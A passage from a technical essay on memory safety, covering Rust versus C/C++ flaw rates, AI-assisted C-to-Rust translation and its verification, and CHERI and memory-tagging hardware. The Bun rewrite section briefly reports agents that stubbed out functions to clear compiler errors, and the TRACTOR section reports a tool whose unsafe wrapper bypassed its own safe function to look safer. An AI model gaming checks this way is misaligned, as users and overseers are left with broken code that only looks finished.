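The Rust density is based on a single flaw, which developers caught before release, in about five million lines of code. Even if four more flaws remained undiscovered, the density would still be a thousand times lower than for C and C++. Rust code is also newer, so people have had less time to find its flaws. If flaws go undetected for 2.5 years on average, as Google assumes in its simulations, people would find about a third of them in the first year. Correcting for that would roughly triple the Rust density.

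Reporting standards may make Rust look less safe in public statistics than it is. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, argues that Rust developers generally consider a library faulty if any safe program could cause a memory error through it, whereas C developers tend to blame the program that misused the library.

Factors other than the choice of language could explain more of the rollback and review figures. Vander Stoep reduced the effect of different teams by comparing changes of similar size by Android's own developers, many of whom write both languages. But nobody assigned tasks to languages at random, and changing old, tangled C++ is probably riskier than extending a new Rust component. The review figures also improved markedly between 2023 and 2024, which Vander Stoep tentatively attributes to growing experience with Rust, so a company new to the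 language may not see the same savings. The difference in memory flaws is too large for any of these factors to explain most of it.

### Why new code matters most

Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. Google explains the decline by the way flaws disappear as code ages: people keep finding and fixing them, so old code that nobody changes has fewer left. If N₀ flaws exist today and half of those remaining disappear every h years, the number left after t years is

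N(t) = N₀ × 2<sup>−t/h</sup>.

An average lifetime of 2.5 years corresponds to a half-life h of about 1.7 years. Suppose an operating system contains 1,000 unknown memory flaws and new C++ code adds 400 a year. At that half-life, people find and fix about 400 a year, so the total stays level. The table compares three policies, treating Rust code as free of memory flaws.

| Policy | Flaws after five years | Flaws in the long run |
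|---|---|---|
| Keep writing new code in C++ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rewrite half the old code in Rust now, but keep writing new code in C++ | 932 | 1,000 |
| Leave the old code alone and write all new code in Rust | 135 | 0 |

A large rewrite achieves little if developers keep adding flaws elsewhere. Google's simulation models a less drastic change, a ten-year switch to safe languages, and the number of flaws still falls even as the amount of unsafe code grows.

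The half-life is uncertain. Google's figures for Android and Chromium imply that new code has 7.4 times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code, but lifetimes from a 2022 study of open-source software imply only 3.4 times as many. Both estimates rely on the lifetimes of flaws that people eventually found, so part of the apparent decline may reflect people searching old code less.

AI has made this problem more serious. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw and the 16-year-old FFmpeg flaw had survived many half-lives before Mythos Preview found them. *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (Axios, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source libraries with little or no prompting. *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports more fixes in one month than the roughly 150 that Google's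 figures imply for all of 2024. The two totals may cover different components, and the November total does not show how many flaws were memory errors or how old they were.

If AI search quadrupled the rate of discovery in the example, the 1,000 flaws would initially be found at a rate of 1,600 a year instead of 400. Defenders who kept up with the fixes would have safer code sooner, but any flaw that attackers found first would give them a way in. Writing new code safely still helps, because it avoids adding new flaws. But owners of exposed systems can no longer assume that old code is safe to leave alone for five years. They can convert it to a safer language or harden it in place.

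### Flaws that remain in Rust programs

About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks. Vander Stoep describes a near-miss, CVE-2025-48530, which was a buffer overflow in unsafe code in the image decoder CrabbyAVIF.

The first vulnerability in the Linux kernel's Rust code, CVE-2025-68260, became public in December 2025. It was in the Rust version of Binder, the driver that passes messages between Android apps. One thread moved the items in a shared list to a private list and released the lock before it had finished with them. If another thread removed an item in the meantime, the two threads could corrupt the list's pointers and crash the kernel. The removal was in an unsafe block, and the comment explaining why it was safe did not cover this case.

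Widely used libraries can have the same problem. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several flaws that Microsoft's AI-powered scanner found, including some that programs written entirely in safe Rust could trigger. The unsafe code did not guard against panics in other code, errors in users' code, or unexpected behavior from the underlying system. *Rusted Types* (Zhuang, Meng and Lyu, 2026) reports 54 new bugs in the 1,000 most popular Rust packages, found with a tool that looks for data treated as the wrong type.

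Rust does little to prevent logic errors. In April 2026, Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, disclosed 44 vulnerabilities in uutils, a Rust rewrite of basic Linux commands. None was a classic memory error. The largest group, according to the Rust consultancy corrode, involved checking a file path in one step and using it in another. Between the two steps, an attacker can replace part of the path with a link to a different file, so a privileged program might delete or overwrite something it never checked. Because of these flaws, Ubuntu 26.04 kept the older C versions of the commands that copy, move and delete files.

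AI tools can also find errors that memory safety does not prevent. An AI-assisted audit of Rust packages, posted to Openwall (2026), confirmed logic errors as well as inputs that made programs panic or run very slowly. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of finding logic errors with language models and found that the simplest worked best. As memory errors become rarer, attackers can use the same methods to look for other vulnerabilities.

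A panic prevents memory corruption, but it can still cause harm. Check Point Research's *Denial of Fuzzing* (2025) describes a flaw in a Rust graphics component of the Windows kernel. A malformed image made the component use an out-of-bounds array index. Rust's check stopped the access, but a panic in the kernel crashes the whole computer. For a flight controller or a hospital monitor, a crash could be as dangerous as a takeover. Runtime Verification's proof that part of Binder never panics is therefore useful even though the code is in Rust.

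### Hardening C and C++ in place

Companies can make existing C and C++ code safer without rewriting it. C++ programs often use arrays through the standard library, and a hardened version of that library checks every index and stops the program if one is out of range. Developers mostly have to recompile. Google reported in November 2024 that these checks slowed its server software by about 0.3% on average and had exposed more than 1,000 bugs.

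C programs usually handle arrays through plain pointers, which a library cannot check. Apple has developed an extension to the Clang compiler that lets programmers state how many elements a pointer covers, and the compiler then adds bounds checks. The extension could stop the overflow in `log_user`, but only after programmers annotate the code.

Bounds checks do not catch use-after-free errors. Fil-C, a compiler for C and C++, adds checks for both out-of-bounds access and use after free, and uses a garbage collector to manage memory. Its developer reports that programs typically run between 1.5 and 4 times slower, which is acceptable on some servers but too slow for many embedded devices. Processors with memory tagging can detect many of the same errors with less overhead.

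Google's *Secure by Design* (2024) therefore recommends using safe languages for new code and gradually moving the rest to a safer subset of C++. Hardening also protects Rust programs from mistakes in their unsafe blocks. Android's memory allocator places inaccessible pages around large blocks of memory, so the CrabbyAVIF overflow would have caused a crash instead of giving an attacker control.

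## Using AI to translate C code into Rust

Translating old C code into Rust could remove most of its memory errors, but few owners can afford to do this by hand. *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026) cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for a billion lines, or $1,000 a line. Language models now produce the Rust code for between a fraction of a cent and about 30 cents a line. It is harder to show that the new program does what the old one did.

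### Why C is hard to translate

A Rust function declares whether it borrows or owns each piece of memory it receives. In C, a parameter `char *p` could point to one character, a string, or an array of any length. The function might free the memory or keep the pointer for later use, and another pointer might refer to the same memory. A translator has to work this out from the rest of the program before it can choose a Rust type.

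The code that shows what a C pointer refers to may be far from where the pointer is declared. In one C library that Intel translated, a data structure has a field of type `void *`, which can point to anything. The only clue that it points to a hash table is a function elsewhere that converts the pointer to that type. Arvinte and Cornelius (2026), in *IDEAS for TRACTOR*, warn that translating such a structure wrongly can spoil the translation of every function that uses it.

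C programs may also depend on undefined behavior, meaning operations for which the C standard sets no rules, such as writing past the end of an array. The standard then defines no correct result for the translator to reproduce, even if the compiled program does the same thing every time.

### One program translated two ways

Wallach uses a small password checker as an example. A lightly adapted version looks like this:

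```c
int main(int argc, char *argv[]) {
  int ok = 0;
  char entry[8];
  strcpy(entry, argv[1]);
  if (strcmp(entry, "s3cr8tpw") == 0)
    ok = 1;
  if (ok)
    puts("Welcome!");
  return 0;
}
```

An overlong password can overflow `entry` into `ok`, and the program then lets in someone who doesn't know the password. Even the correct password overflows, because its eight characters and final zero need nine bytes. The program often still works, because that zero may overwrite a byte that was already zero.

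C2Rust is a rule-based translator that replaces each C construct with a matching Rust one. Shortened, its style of translation looks like this:

```rust
unsafe fn main_0(argc: c_int, argv: *mut *mut c_char) -> c_int {
    let mut ok: c_int = 0;
    let mut entry: [c_char; 8] = [0; 8];
    strcpy(entry.as_mut_ptr(), *argv.offset(1));
    if strcmp(entry.as_ptr(), c"s3cr8tpw".as_ptr()) == 0 { ok = 1; }
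    if ok != 0 { puts(c"Welcome!".as_ptr()); }
    return 0;
}
```

This is Rust, but the `unsafe` marking allows the same `strcpy` to overflow the same buffer, so the vulnerability is still there. Wallach also asked Google's Gemini model for safe, idiomatic Rust, and it produced essentially this:

```rust
fn main() {
    let password = if let Some(arg) = args().nth(1) { arg } else { return; };
    if password == "s3cr8tpw" { println!("Welcome!"); }
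}
```

A Rust string has room for whatever the user typed, so Gemini's translation removes the overflow. It also handles a missing password, which would probably crash the C program. The translation, which Wallach considers perfect, behaves differently from the C program on some harmless inputs. Rust's `args()` panics if an argument isn't valid Unicode, whereas the C program rejects a short password of this kind. A translation that kept the eight-byte buffer in safe Rust would have been worse, because a bounds check would panic on the correct password.

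### A combined pipeline

Many newer tools combine a language model with conventional program analysis. Intel's IDEAS works through a project in six steps:

1. **Split the program.** Conventional software lists the functions, data structures and global variables, and orders them so that each comes after the items it depends on. Items that depend on each other in a circle stay together.
2. **Infer types and ownership.** The software collects code that shows how the program uses the item, giving priority to code with difficult pointers. For a data structure, the model also writes functions that convert values from C to Rust and back, with tests that nothing gets lost on the way.
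3. **Translate.** The model receives the item, the collected code and several pages of instructions on how to express common C patterns in Rust.
4. **Compile.** A line at the top of each file forbids unsafe code. If the compiler rejects the result, IDEAS asks the model again.
5. **Test against the original.** The model writes a wrapper that gives the Rust function the same interface as the C function. IDEAS swaps it into the C program and runs the available tests on the hybrid.
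6. **Repair.** If a test fails, IDEAS translates the item again from scratch. Other tools show the model the failure and ask for a correction.

The wrappers need unsafe code, but developers can remove them once no C code calls the library.

Canonical is funding a three-year PhD project at the University of Bristol on a similar design. The project aims to translate codebases with hundreds of thousands of lines, according to *Investing in automated C to Rust translation* (2026). The test cases are AppArmor, which restricts what programs on Ubuntu can do, and snap-confine, which sets up the sandbox for Ubuntu's app packages. Canonical has not committed to replacing either one with its Rust translation.

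ACTOR, from the University of Washington, leaves more decisions to the model. It instructs an ordinary coding agent to translate the whole project, then to write tests that compare the Rust with the C. Schesch and Ernst report in *Agentic C to Rust translation* that on SPHINCS+, a cryptographic library with 128 build configurations, ACTOR got 36 configurations right without the testing stage and all 128 with it.

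### The TRACTOR program

TRACTOR, a DARPA program managed by Wallach, supported both IDEAS and ACTOR. The program aims to produce Rust of the quality a skilled developer would write, according to DARPA's *Translating All C to Rust*. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) reports that six teams started work in June 2025, one with a $5 million award.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluates the tools. *TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes two sets of small programs, the second of which adds harder features such as heap memory and shared changeable data. It also describes three larger projects, the largest of which is a modified version of libgit2, a library of about 100,000 lines that implements the version-control system Git. The evaluators compare outputs, count unsafe operations, measure speed and grade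 the style of the code. Counting unsafe operations is not enough by itself. For example, one team's tool produced a safe function alongside an unsafe wrapper that did the whole computation without calling the safe function.

Schesch and Ernst compared several tools on 338 TRACTOR cases. Each configuration of SPHINCS+ counts as a case, so the table also shows the results without SPHINCS+.

| Tool | Method | Passed, of 338 | Passed without SPHINCS+, of 210 | Unsafe share of code |
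|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR (with the Kiro agent) | Agent that translates and tests | 325 | 197 | 50% |
| C2Rust | Fixed rules | 204 | 204 | 70% |
| C2SaferRust | C2Rust, then rewriting by a model | 154 | 154 | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | One request per project | 154 | 154 | 10% |

ACTOR's lead over C2Rust comes entirely from SPHINCS+, where C2Rust failed every configuration because two of the library's files declare the same function with different return types. On the other cases, C2Rust passed slightly more tests than ACTOR.

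Much of ACTOR's unsafe code is there because TRACTOR's libraries must work as drop-in replacements for C ones. On CRUST-Bench, a benchmark without this requirement, only 1% of ACTOR's code was unsafe. ACTOR passed the tests for 56 of 87 projects, or 82 when given the tests. Schesch and Ernst found that in 21 of the 26 additional projects, the tests depended on something that could not be inferred from the C code.

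Larger programs are harder to translate. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) presents Rustine, which translated 23 programs of up to 13,200 lines. All the translations compiled, and they passed 87% of the checks in their test suites. Where tests failed, developers needed 4.5 hours on average to complete the translation. When DARPA's evaluators ran the six teams' tools on libgit2, they found only one result close to correct, which Schesch and Ernst say was ACTOR's.

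Intel translated about 112,000 lines of libgit2 and its command-line program separately, and deliberately left out the existing tests. The Rust version compiled and contained no unsafe code, so the compiler guaranteed memory safety. But `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. One cause was that the program compared two memory addresses instead of their contents. A developer working with an AI agent needed eight hours and $6.50 of AI use to get `git blame` working and a standard benchmark running without crashes.

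### The Bun rewrite

The best-documented large AI rewrite of 2026 was the port of Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside the browser, from Zig to Rust. Like C, Zig leaves memory management to the programmer. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Anthropic's models to port Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so it has an interest in the port's success.

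Sumner spent about three hours working out with the model how to express Zig patterns in Rust. Agents then traced how long each field of each data structure had to stay valid. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448 files. For each change, two other agents saw only the new code and were told to find faults in it. The first complete version had about 16,000 compiler errors, and some agents got rid of theirs by replacing functions with empty stubs until Sumner changed their instructions.

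Sumner merged the port after it passed Bun's whole test suite on six platforms, with no tests removed. On Linux the suite makes almost 1.4 million checks. The AI use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, and he estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of AI security review and addressed the findings. It also fuzzed Bun's parsers 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. The port introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, the Zig code did necessary work inside an `assert`. The Rust port used `debug_assert!`, which the compiler drops from release builds along with any work inside it, so the feature broke only in those builds.

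The Rust version of Bun fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig release. The port also carried over an indexing error that could previously write past the end of an array on Linux and macOS, but caused a panic in Rust. About 4% of the Rust code is in unsafe blocks, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries. Sumner says that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the port since June, and Willison (2026) found evidence of the port in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner mentions no outside security audit.

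*Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* quotes a December 2025 job post by Microsoft's Galen Hunt, who aims to eliminate the company's C and C++ by 2030, at a rate of a million lines per engineer per month. Sumner worked faster than that for 11 days, but he had an unusually thorough test suite that did not depend on the language Bun was written in. Wallach notes that old code often lacks good tests.

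### Checking that two programs are equivalent

Let D be the set of inputs on which the C program's behavior is defined, and let C(x) and R(x) be everything the C and Rust programs output on input x. The translation is correct if

R(x) = C(x) for every x in D.

For inputs outside D, such as an overlong password, the translator has to choose whether the Rust program should copy what the compiled C program happens to do or stop with an error. Okhravi and colleagues consider a silent change in behavior the most dangerous choice.

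| Method | What it compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Both programs on chosen inputs | Other inputs, and any output the tests ignore |
| Differential fuzzing | Both programs on many generated inputs | Inputs the generator rarely or never produces |
| Symbolic checking | Both programs on all inputs within set limits | Inputs beyond the limits, and code that the checker replaces with a stand-in |
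| Proof | Both programs on all of D | Errors in the mathematical models of C and Rust |

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) ran the published translations of 11 tools against the original C. It found faulty translations from all 11 tools, with 160 defects in total, including 93 wrong outputs or crashes on ordinary inputs. The tools' own checks had accepted 86 faulty translations, 81 of them without ever comparing the programs on an input that exposes the defect. One translation of the Unix command `tail` printed the last three lines of a file when asked for the last three bytes.

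Symbolic checks also missed errors. One C function computes n(2n − 1), but its Rust translation computed n². For n = 3, the results are 15 and 9. The tool's records show that the translation passed a model checker, which is supposed to examine every input within its limits. However, a setup mistake kept the checker from reaching the comparison. Even with a correct setup, it would have missed the error, because it considered only n = 0 and n = 1, where the formulas agree.

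Hassnain also tested 149 of ACTOR's translations and found defects in 36, of which 26 had passed TRACTOR's hidden tests. About half of ACTOR's defects involved reading numbers, such as rejecting a number with a space before it. Few of these would matter to an attacker, but they could break software that relies on the old behavior. The true number of defects across the 11 tools is probably higher than 160, since Hassnain's tests caught only 20% to 91% of the bugs he planted to measure how well the tests detect defects.

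AI can help write better tests. Intel had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 C libraries. The tests exercised 88% of the branches in the code on average, at a cost of $13 per library. These tests guided translation as well as expert-written ones did, but a test can cover a branch without trying every value that can reach it.

A full proof that the Rust translation matches the original would resemble the refinement proof for seL4, with the C program as the specification. It would need loop invariants and a precise account of how pointers in C correspond to values in Rust. Even with such a proof, the translation would keep any logic errors in the C program.

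### The Great Refactor

In *The Great Refactor*, Bradley and Sastry propose using AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030. A temporary nonprofit would do the work for about $100 million over five years. It would choose widely used libraries with few maintainers and enough tests to check a translation, starting with areas such as parsers and network protocols.

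| Item | Five-year cost |
|---|---|
| Staff, including 15 Rust engineers to check translations | $69.9 million |
| Grants to open-source maintainers | $10 million |
| Administration | $8.25 million |
| AI services | $5 million |
| Outside attack testing and bug bounties | $5 million |

At $1 a line, this would cost a thousandth of the industry estimate for rewriting by hand. The AI budget is plausible but uncertain. AI use for 100 million lines would cost about $2.3 million at Intel's rate for libgit2, but $31 million at Bun's rate.

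Human review is the tighter limit, because each of the 15 Rust engineers would have to check about 6,000 lines every working day for five years. Nobody can review code carefully at that rate, so the plan depends on automatic checks much better than the ones Hassnain examined. The selection criteria also conflict, because libraries with few maintainers often have few tests.

Bradley and Sastry estimate savings of $2 billion. They assume that attackers exploit 0.5% of vulnerabilities at an average cost of $4.8 million, and that each vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. Their estimate implies roughly 74,000 memory vulnerabilities in the 100 million lines, somewhat fewer than Google's figures for Android's C and C++ code suggest. The savings also require people to install the new libraries, which Bradley and Sastry acknowledge the plan does not ensure.

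### Objections and replies

Translation can add logic errors to code that people have spent decades correcting. Bradley and Sastry propose addressing this with automated comparison, expert review and translation in small steps. People also make errors when rewriting code. The uutils rewrite of Linux commands had 44 vulnerabilities, and when people translated the C tests for CRUST-Bench into Rust, 13 of the 100 test suites contained errors. For a library exposed to hostile input, exchanging many memory errors for a few logic errors is probably worthwhile. The case is weaker for a stable program that handles only trusted data.

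Maintainers may not want the translated code. In *DARPA TRACTOR program*, a discussion on a Rust forum, one developer worried that C programmers would have to learn Rust to maintain convoluted machine-made code, and suggested using the same technology to produce cleaner C. Cleaner C would keep the maintainers, but the C compiler would not stop them from adding new memory errors. Sumner reduced the problem for Bun by keeping the structure of the old code so that his team could still navigate it. The Great Refactor would fund grants, documentation and help with migration, but volunteers could still decline to take over a library they did not write.

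During a slow rewrite, developers also have to maintain two versions. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can grow to 18 months or more because developers keep adding features to the old version that the new one then needs. AI shortens this period, and an 11-day port leaves little time for the versions to diverge. But Bun's owners could retire the Zig version. If an outside group translates a library and its maintainers continue with the C version, someone has to port every later fix to Rust or translate and check the library again.

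## Processors that enforce memory safety

Owners of old C and C++ code can keep it almost unchanged, rather than translating it, and run it on a processor that stops invalid memory accesses. Ordinary processors already isolate programs from each other, using the address tables that seL4 relies on. But within a program, a pointer is just a number, and any instruction can treat any number as an address.

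CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) extends a processor's instruction set, the list of commands it can execute. Microsoft's *An Armful of CHERIs* (2022) dates it to a project that the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began in 2010 with DARPA funding. CHERI replaces numeric pointers with capabilities. The seL4 kernel keeps all capabilities in its own memory, whereas a CHERI program holds them in registers and ordinary memory, where the processor protects them.

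### What a capability contains

If `buf`, the 16-byte buffer in `log_user`, starts at address 0x1000, its capability looks like this:

| Part | Meaning | Value for `buf` |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Where the pointer currently points | 0x1000 |
| Bounds | The lowest address it may access, and the first address past the end | 0x1000 and 0x1010 |
| Permissions | Whether it allows reading, writing or running code | Read and write |
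| Validity tag | Whether this is a genuine capability | 1 |

On a 64-bit processor, the address takes 64 bits and the bounds and permissions another 64, so pointers double in size. The hardware stores one more bit, the tag, where ordinary instructions cannot reach it. The bounds are compressed, so they are exact for small objects but may be rounded for large ones. Memory allocators compensate by adding padding.

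### How the processor stops an overflow and a forged pointer

Before each memory access, the processor checks the capability's tag and permissions, and whether every address A that the access touches satisfies

base ≤ A < top.

Suppose an attacker sends `log_user` a 40-character name. The copying function `strcpy` still does not check the buffer's size, but the capability it receives includes the bounds. The first 16 bytes fit. The 17th would go to 0x1010, which is not below the top, so the processor raises an exception instead of writing it. The operating system then normally ends the program, and the return address never changes.

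Suppose a different flaw lets the attacker overwrite a pointer stored in memory, and she replaces its address with that of an encryption key. Every aligned 16-byte block has its own tag, and an ordinary write to any byte in the block sets the tag to zero, so the processor raises an exception when the program tries to use the altered pointer. Writing the exact bit pattern of a valid capability doesn't help her, because that also leaves the tag at zero.

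An attacker may still be able to make the program copy one genuine capability over another. In *Understanding the Security Impact of CHERI on the Operating System Kernel*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note that swapping return addresses this way could redirect a program, although simple stack overflows no longer work.

### The rule against gaining authority

Programs constantly derive new capabilities from old ones, for example when they divide a block of memory into smaller objects. Under the monotonicity rule, if an instruction derives a valid capability c′ from c, then

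bounds(c′) ⊆ bounds(c) and permissions(c′) ⊆ permissions(c).

An instruction that tries to widen a capability's bounds or permissions either raises an exception or produces an invalid capability, with a tag of zero. The system starts with root capabilities that typically cover all of memory (RISC-V International, 2024). The operating system derives a smaller capability for each program, and the program's allocator derives one for each object. Each step can only reduce authority, so a capability for one object can't be used to derive one for all of memory. However, Arm's prototype has a privileged instruction that can create valid capabilities, so system software has to prevent all other software from using it.

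One badly designed instruction among hundreds could break the rule, so researchers have produced machine-checked proofs that it holds for two complete instruction sets, CHERI-MIPS and Arm's Morello. The proofs show that running code cannot gain more authority than it could already reach, until it transfers control to other code. *A Security Analysis of CheriBSD and Morello Linux* (2026) also cites Morello-Cerise, a 2025 proof that Morello supports strong encapsulation, meaning that code can protect its private data from unknown code running alongside it. These theorems cover only the definitions of the instructions, so the circuits that implement them remain in the trusted computing base.

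### Building compartments

Code on a CHERI processor can access only the memory it can reach through the capabilities in its registers and any further capabilities those let it load. Designers can use this to divide a program into compartments. For example, a video player could give its decoder read access to the compressed file, and write access to the finished frames and some working memory. An attacker who took over the decoder could corrupt the picture but could not read the user's passwords, because the decoder has no chain of capabilities leading to them.

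Compartments call each other through sealed capabilities, which the holder cannot alter or use to read memory. Jumping to a sealed capability unseals it and starts the called function at its beginning, so the caller cannot skip a security check by entering halfway through.

Operating systems can isolate components by running them as separate processes, but large numbers of processes slow a computer down. Microsoft estimates that creating a CHERI compartment can take as little computation as allocating a block of memory. Keeping track of what each compartment can reach is harder. If trusted code links an item from its own list to an item in a compartment's list, it may later follow a pointer that an attacker controls. C cannot express which links are allowed, so designers can undermine the isolation by mistake, as they can by misplacing a capability in seL4.

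### Revoking pointers to freed memory

Bounds and tags do not prevent use after free. After a program frees an object, old capabilities to it still have valid tags and correct bounds. If the allocator reuses the memory, they give access to whatever object is there now. CHERI systems therefore revoke old capabilities before reusing memory:

1. The allocator puts freed memory in quarantine.
2. A sweep searches the program's memory and registers for capabilities, which it can recognize by their tags.
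3. The sweep invalidates every capability that points into the quarantined memory.
4. The allocator can then reuse the memory.

An old pointer may reach the old object until the sweep is complete, but it can never reach a new one. A simple sweep could pause a program for several seconds. Cornucopia skips pages that contain no capabilities and does most of the sweep while the program runs. *PICASSO* (2026) adds colors to capabilities so the protection can scale to programs with millions of allocations.

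Li and colleagues point out that revocation does not cover objects on the stack. The kernel of CheriBSD, the CHERI version of the FreeBSD operating system, also lacks revocation. Kernels allocate and free memory so often that it is unclear whether revocation can be fast enough in a kernel.

### How many vulnerabilities CHERI would stop

Researchers have estimated CHERI's benefits by judging which past vulnerabilities it would have blocked. In *Security Analysis of CHERI ISA*, Joly, ElSherei and Amar (2020) assessed the memory errors reported to Microsoft in 2019 and concluded that CHERI, combined with other defenses, would have stopped at least two thirds of them. The table gives Microsoft's later breakdown, along with results from Li and colleagues and from Watson, Laurie and Richardson's (2021) study of desktop software, *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software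 Ecosystem*.

| Vulnerabilities examined | Stopped without revocation | Stopped with revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to Microsoft in 2019 | 43% | Almost 70% |
| 439 in the Linux and FreeBSD kernels | 35% | 61% |
| Linux device drivers only | 38% | 70% |
| X11 display system | Not estimated | 91% |
| Qt interface library | Not estimated | 82% |
| KDE desktop | Not estimated | 43% |

Microsoft's original analysis covered only memory errors. If these made up 70% of Microsoft's vulnerabilities, stopping two thirds of them would stop about 47% of all its vulnerabilities. The kernel figures already include other kinds of flaws. CheriBSD's kernel has no revocation, so 35% is closer to what CHERI would achieve there today.

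Li and colleagues compared CHERI with Rust, which would have blocked 84% of the driver flaws. CHERI does not stop a program from freeing the same object twice or from reading leftover data in uninitialized memory. It also does not stop most logic errors, such as a missing permission check. But Li and colleagues found that it blocks the most severe flaws, those that could let an attacker read or write kernel memory and gain higher privileges.

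"Stopped" usually means an attack crashes the program instead of taking control of it. A safe language would turn some of these crashes into compile-time errors.

### Adapting software and its effect on speed

Watson and colleagues adapted about six million lines of desktop software to CHERI and had to change only 0.026% of them, or roughly 1,600 lines. The study took three person-months. However, they ran the software in an emulator with limited testing, and left out difficult components such as the JavaScript engine. Watson leads the CHERI project at Cambridge, and his coauthors helped develop the technology. Independent adversarial testing would make the results more convincing.

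Code that treats pointers as ordinary integers takes more work to port, and operating-system kernels contain a lot of it. Shaw (2025) reports in *CHERI Linux* that his company, Codasip, had changed 4,133 files and inserted 115,253 lines to run the Linux kernel with capabilities. The insertions equal about 0.3% of the kernel's roughly 40 million lines, around ten times the rate for the desktop. Porting the FreeBSD kernel took seven months and built on years of earlier CHERI work. The effort seems manageable for ordinary applications, since over 10,000 open-source packages have been ported to CheriBSD, according to the CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Roadmap for Linux*.

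Larger pointers also slow some programs down. A linked-list item with two pointers and an eight-byte number normally takes 24 bytes. With capabilities it needs 48, including padding, so only half as many items fit in the processor's cache. *Should Your Database Systems Use Hardware-Assisted Memory Safety Extensions in Production?* (2026) confirms this slowdown for pointer-heavy work on Morello, and finds further overhead when several threads update capabilities at once. Programs that mostly process large blocks of text or images have fewer pointers and should slow down less.

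Microsoft observed that security technologies rarely become widespread if they slow software by more than 5%. CHERI will probably end up slowing software less than it does on Morello, because Arm built Morello by modifying an existing server processor as little as possible instead of designing one around capabilities.

### From a research board to commercial chips

Before Arm's Morello board, the most advanced CHERI processor ran at 50 MHz on reprogrammable hardware. Chipmakers had little reason to sell CHERI processors without software for them, while developers had little reason to adapt software for processors they couldn't buy. The UK government tried to break this deadlock with Digital Security by Design, a program that Light Blue Touchpaper's *Assessing the Viability of an Open-Source CHERI Desktop Software Ecosystem* (2021) values at £187 million. The program funded software development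 and the Morello board, which has four 2.5 GHz cores. Arm began shipping a limited number of the boards to industry partners in January 2022.

UKRI, the UK's research funding agency, claims in its review of the program that recompiling for CHERI could mitigate 100% of historically reported memory-safety vulnerabilities (UKRI, 2025). The analyses it cites give figures from 70% to 100% depending on the software, and the double frees and uninitialized memory in the kernel study show that 100% is too high as a general figure.

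Small devices may get commercial CHERI chips first. Microsoft's *What's the smallest variety of CHERI?* (2022) describes research into adapting CHERI for the cheapest microcontrollers, which have only tens to hundreds of kilobytes of memory. This work led to CHERIoT. Its hardware stops overflows and use after free, and its operating system divides software into compartments. The CHERIoT project released version 1.0 of the specification in November 2025, with two processor designs that implement it (CHERIoT, 2025).

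At that time, the first ICENI chips from the British company SCI Semiconductor were on their way back from the factory, and the company planned mass production for 2026. It raised £5 million in September 2026 to expand production (Today's Startup News, *SCI Semiconductor Raises £5M*, 2026). In November, Hackett's *SCI Semiconductor* (2026) still described the company as developing the chips, so it is unclear whether they are available in volume.

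A common RISC-V standard would let different companies' chips use the same compilers and operating systems. *Standardisation Status* (Kurd, 2026) reported in April that the CHERI specification was under architecture review and would probably be ratified in the third quarter. The compiler project LLVM added initial support in May, based on a draft. RISC-V International's *RISC-V Vote Status* shows broad support for extending the CHERI group's work by a year, but as of August 2026 it listed no vote to freeze or ratify the specification. Until the freeze, instruction encodings can change, so chipmakers who build to a draft risk incompatibility.

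### Why memory tagging reached phones first

Memory tagging offers weaker protection but needs far fewer changes to software. Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) gives every 16-byte block of memory a four-bit tag, a number from 0 to 15. A pointer carries a matching tag in its otherwise unused top bits. If the two tags differ when a program uses the pointer, the processor detects an error. When the program frees a block, the allocator changes the block's tag, so old pointers usually stop matching.

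If tags are random, a wrong pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of passing, or 6.25%. An attacker with n independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

1 − (15/16)<sup>n</sup>,

which exceeds one half after 11 attempts. Failed attempts normally crash the program, so tagging protects best when someone notices repeated crashes or the system stops restarting the program. An attack that needs three wrong pointers to pass in a row has only a 1 in 4,096 chance. Allocators can also give neighboring objects different tags, which ensures that the processor catches any overflow running from one into the next.

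These odds no longer apply if the attacker learns the tag, for instance by reading an existing pointer, because she can then forge a pointer that always passes the tag check. CHERI does not depend on secrets, so reading every bit of a capability would not let her forge one.

Tagged pointers keep their normal size, and most existing programs run without recompilation. A phone maker can therefore protect a lot of software by changing the operating system and its allocators. Google offered Arm's Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) on the Pixel 8 in 2023, mainly as an option for developers. Apple went further in September 2025 with Memory Integrity Enforcement, which is always on for the iPhone 17's kernel and more than 70 system processes. It combines an enhanced form of MTE with allocators that separate different types of data and measures that keep the tags secret. Apple designs both the processor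 and the operating system, so it did not have to wait for other companies to agree on a standard.

### New hardware or new code

Rewriting the six million lines of desktop software by hand would cost $6 billion at the industry estimate of $1,000 a line. AI has considerably narrowed CHERI's cost advantage. At the rates for Intel's and Bun's translations, translating that much code would take between about $140,000 and $1.9 million of AI use, plus the cost of having people check the result. Recompiling for CHERI still preserves the program's logic, so nobody has to show that a new program matches the old one.

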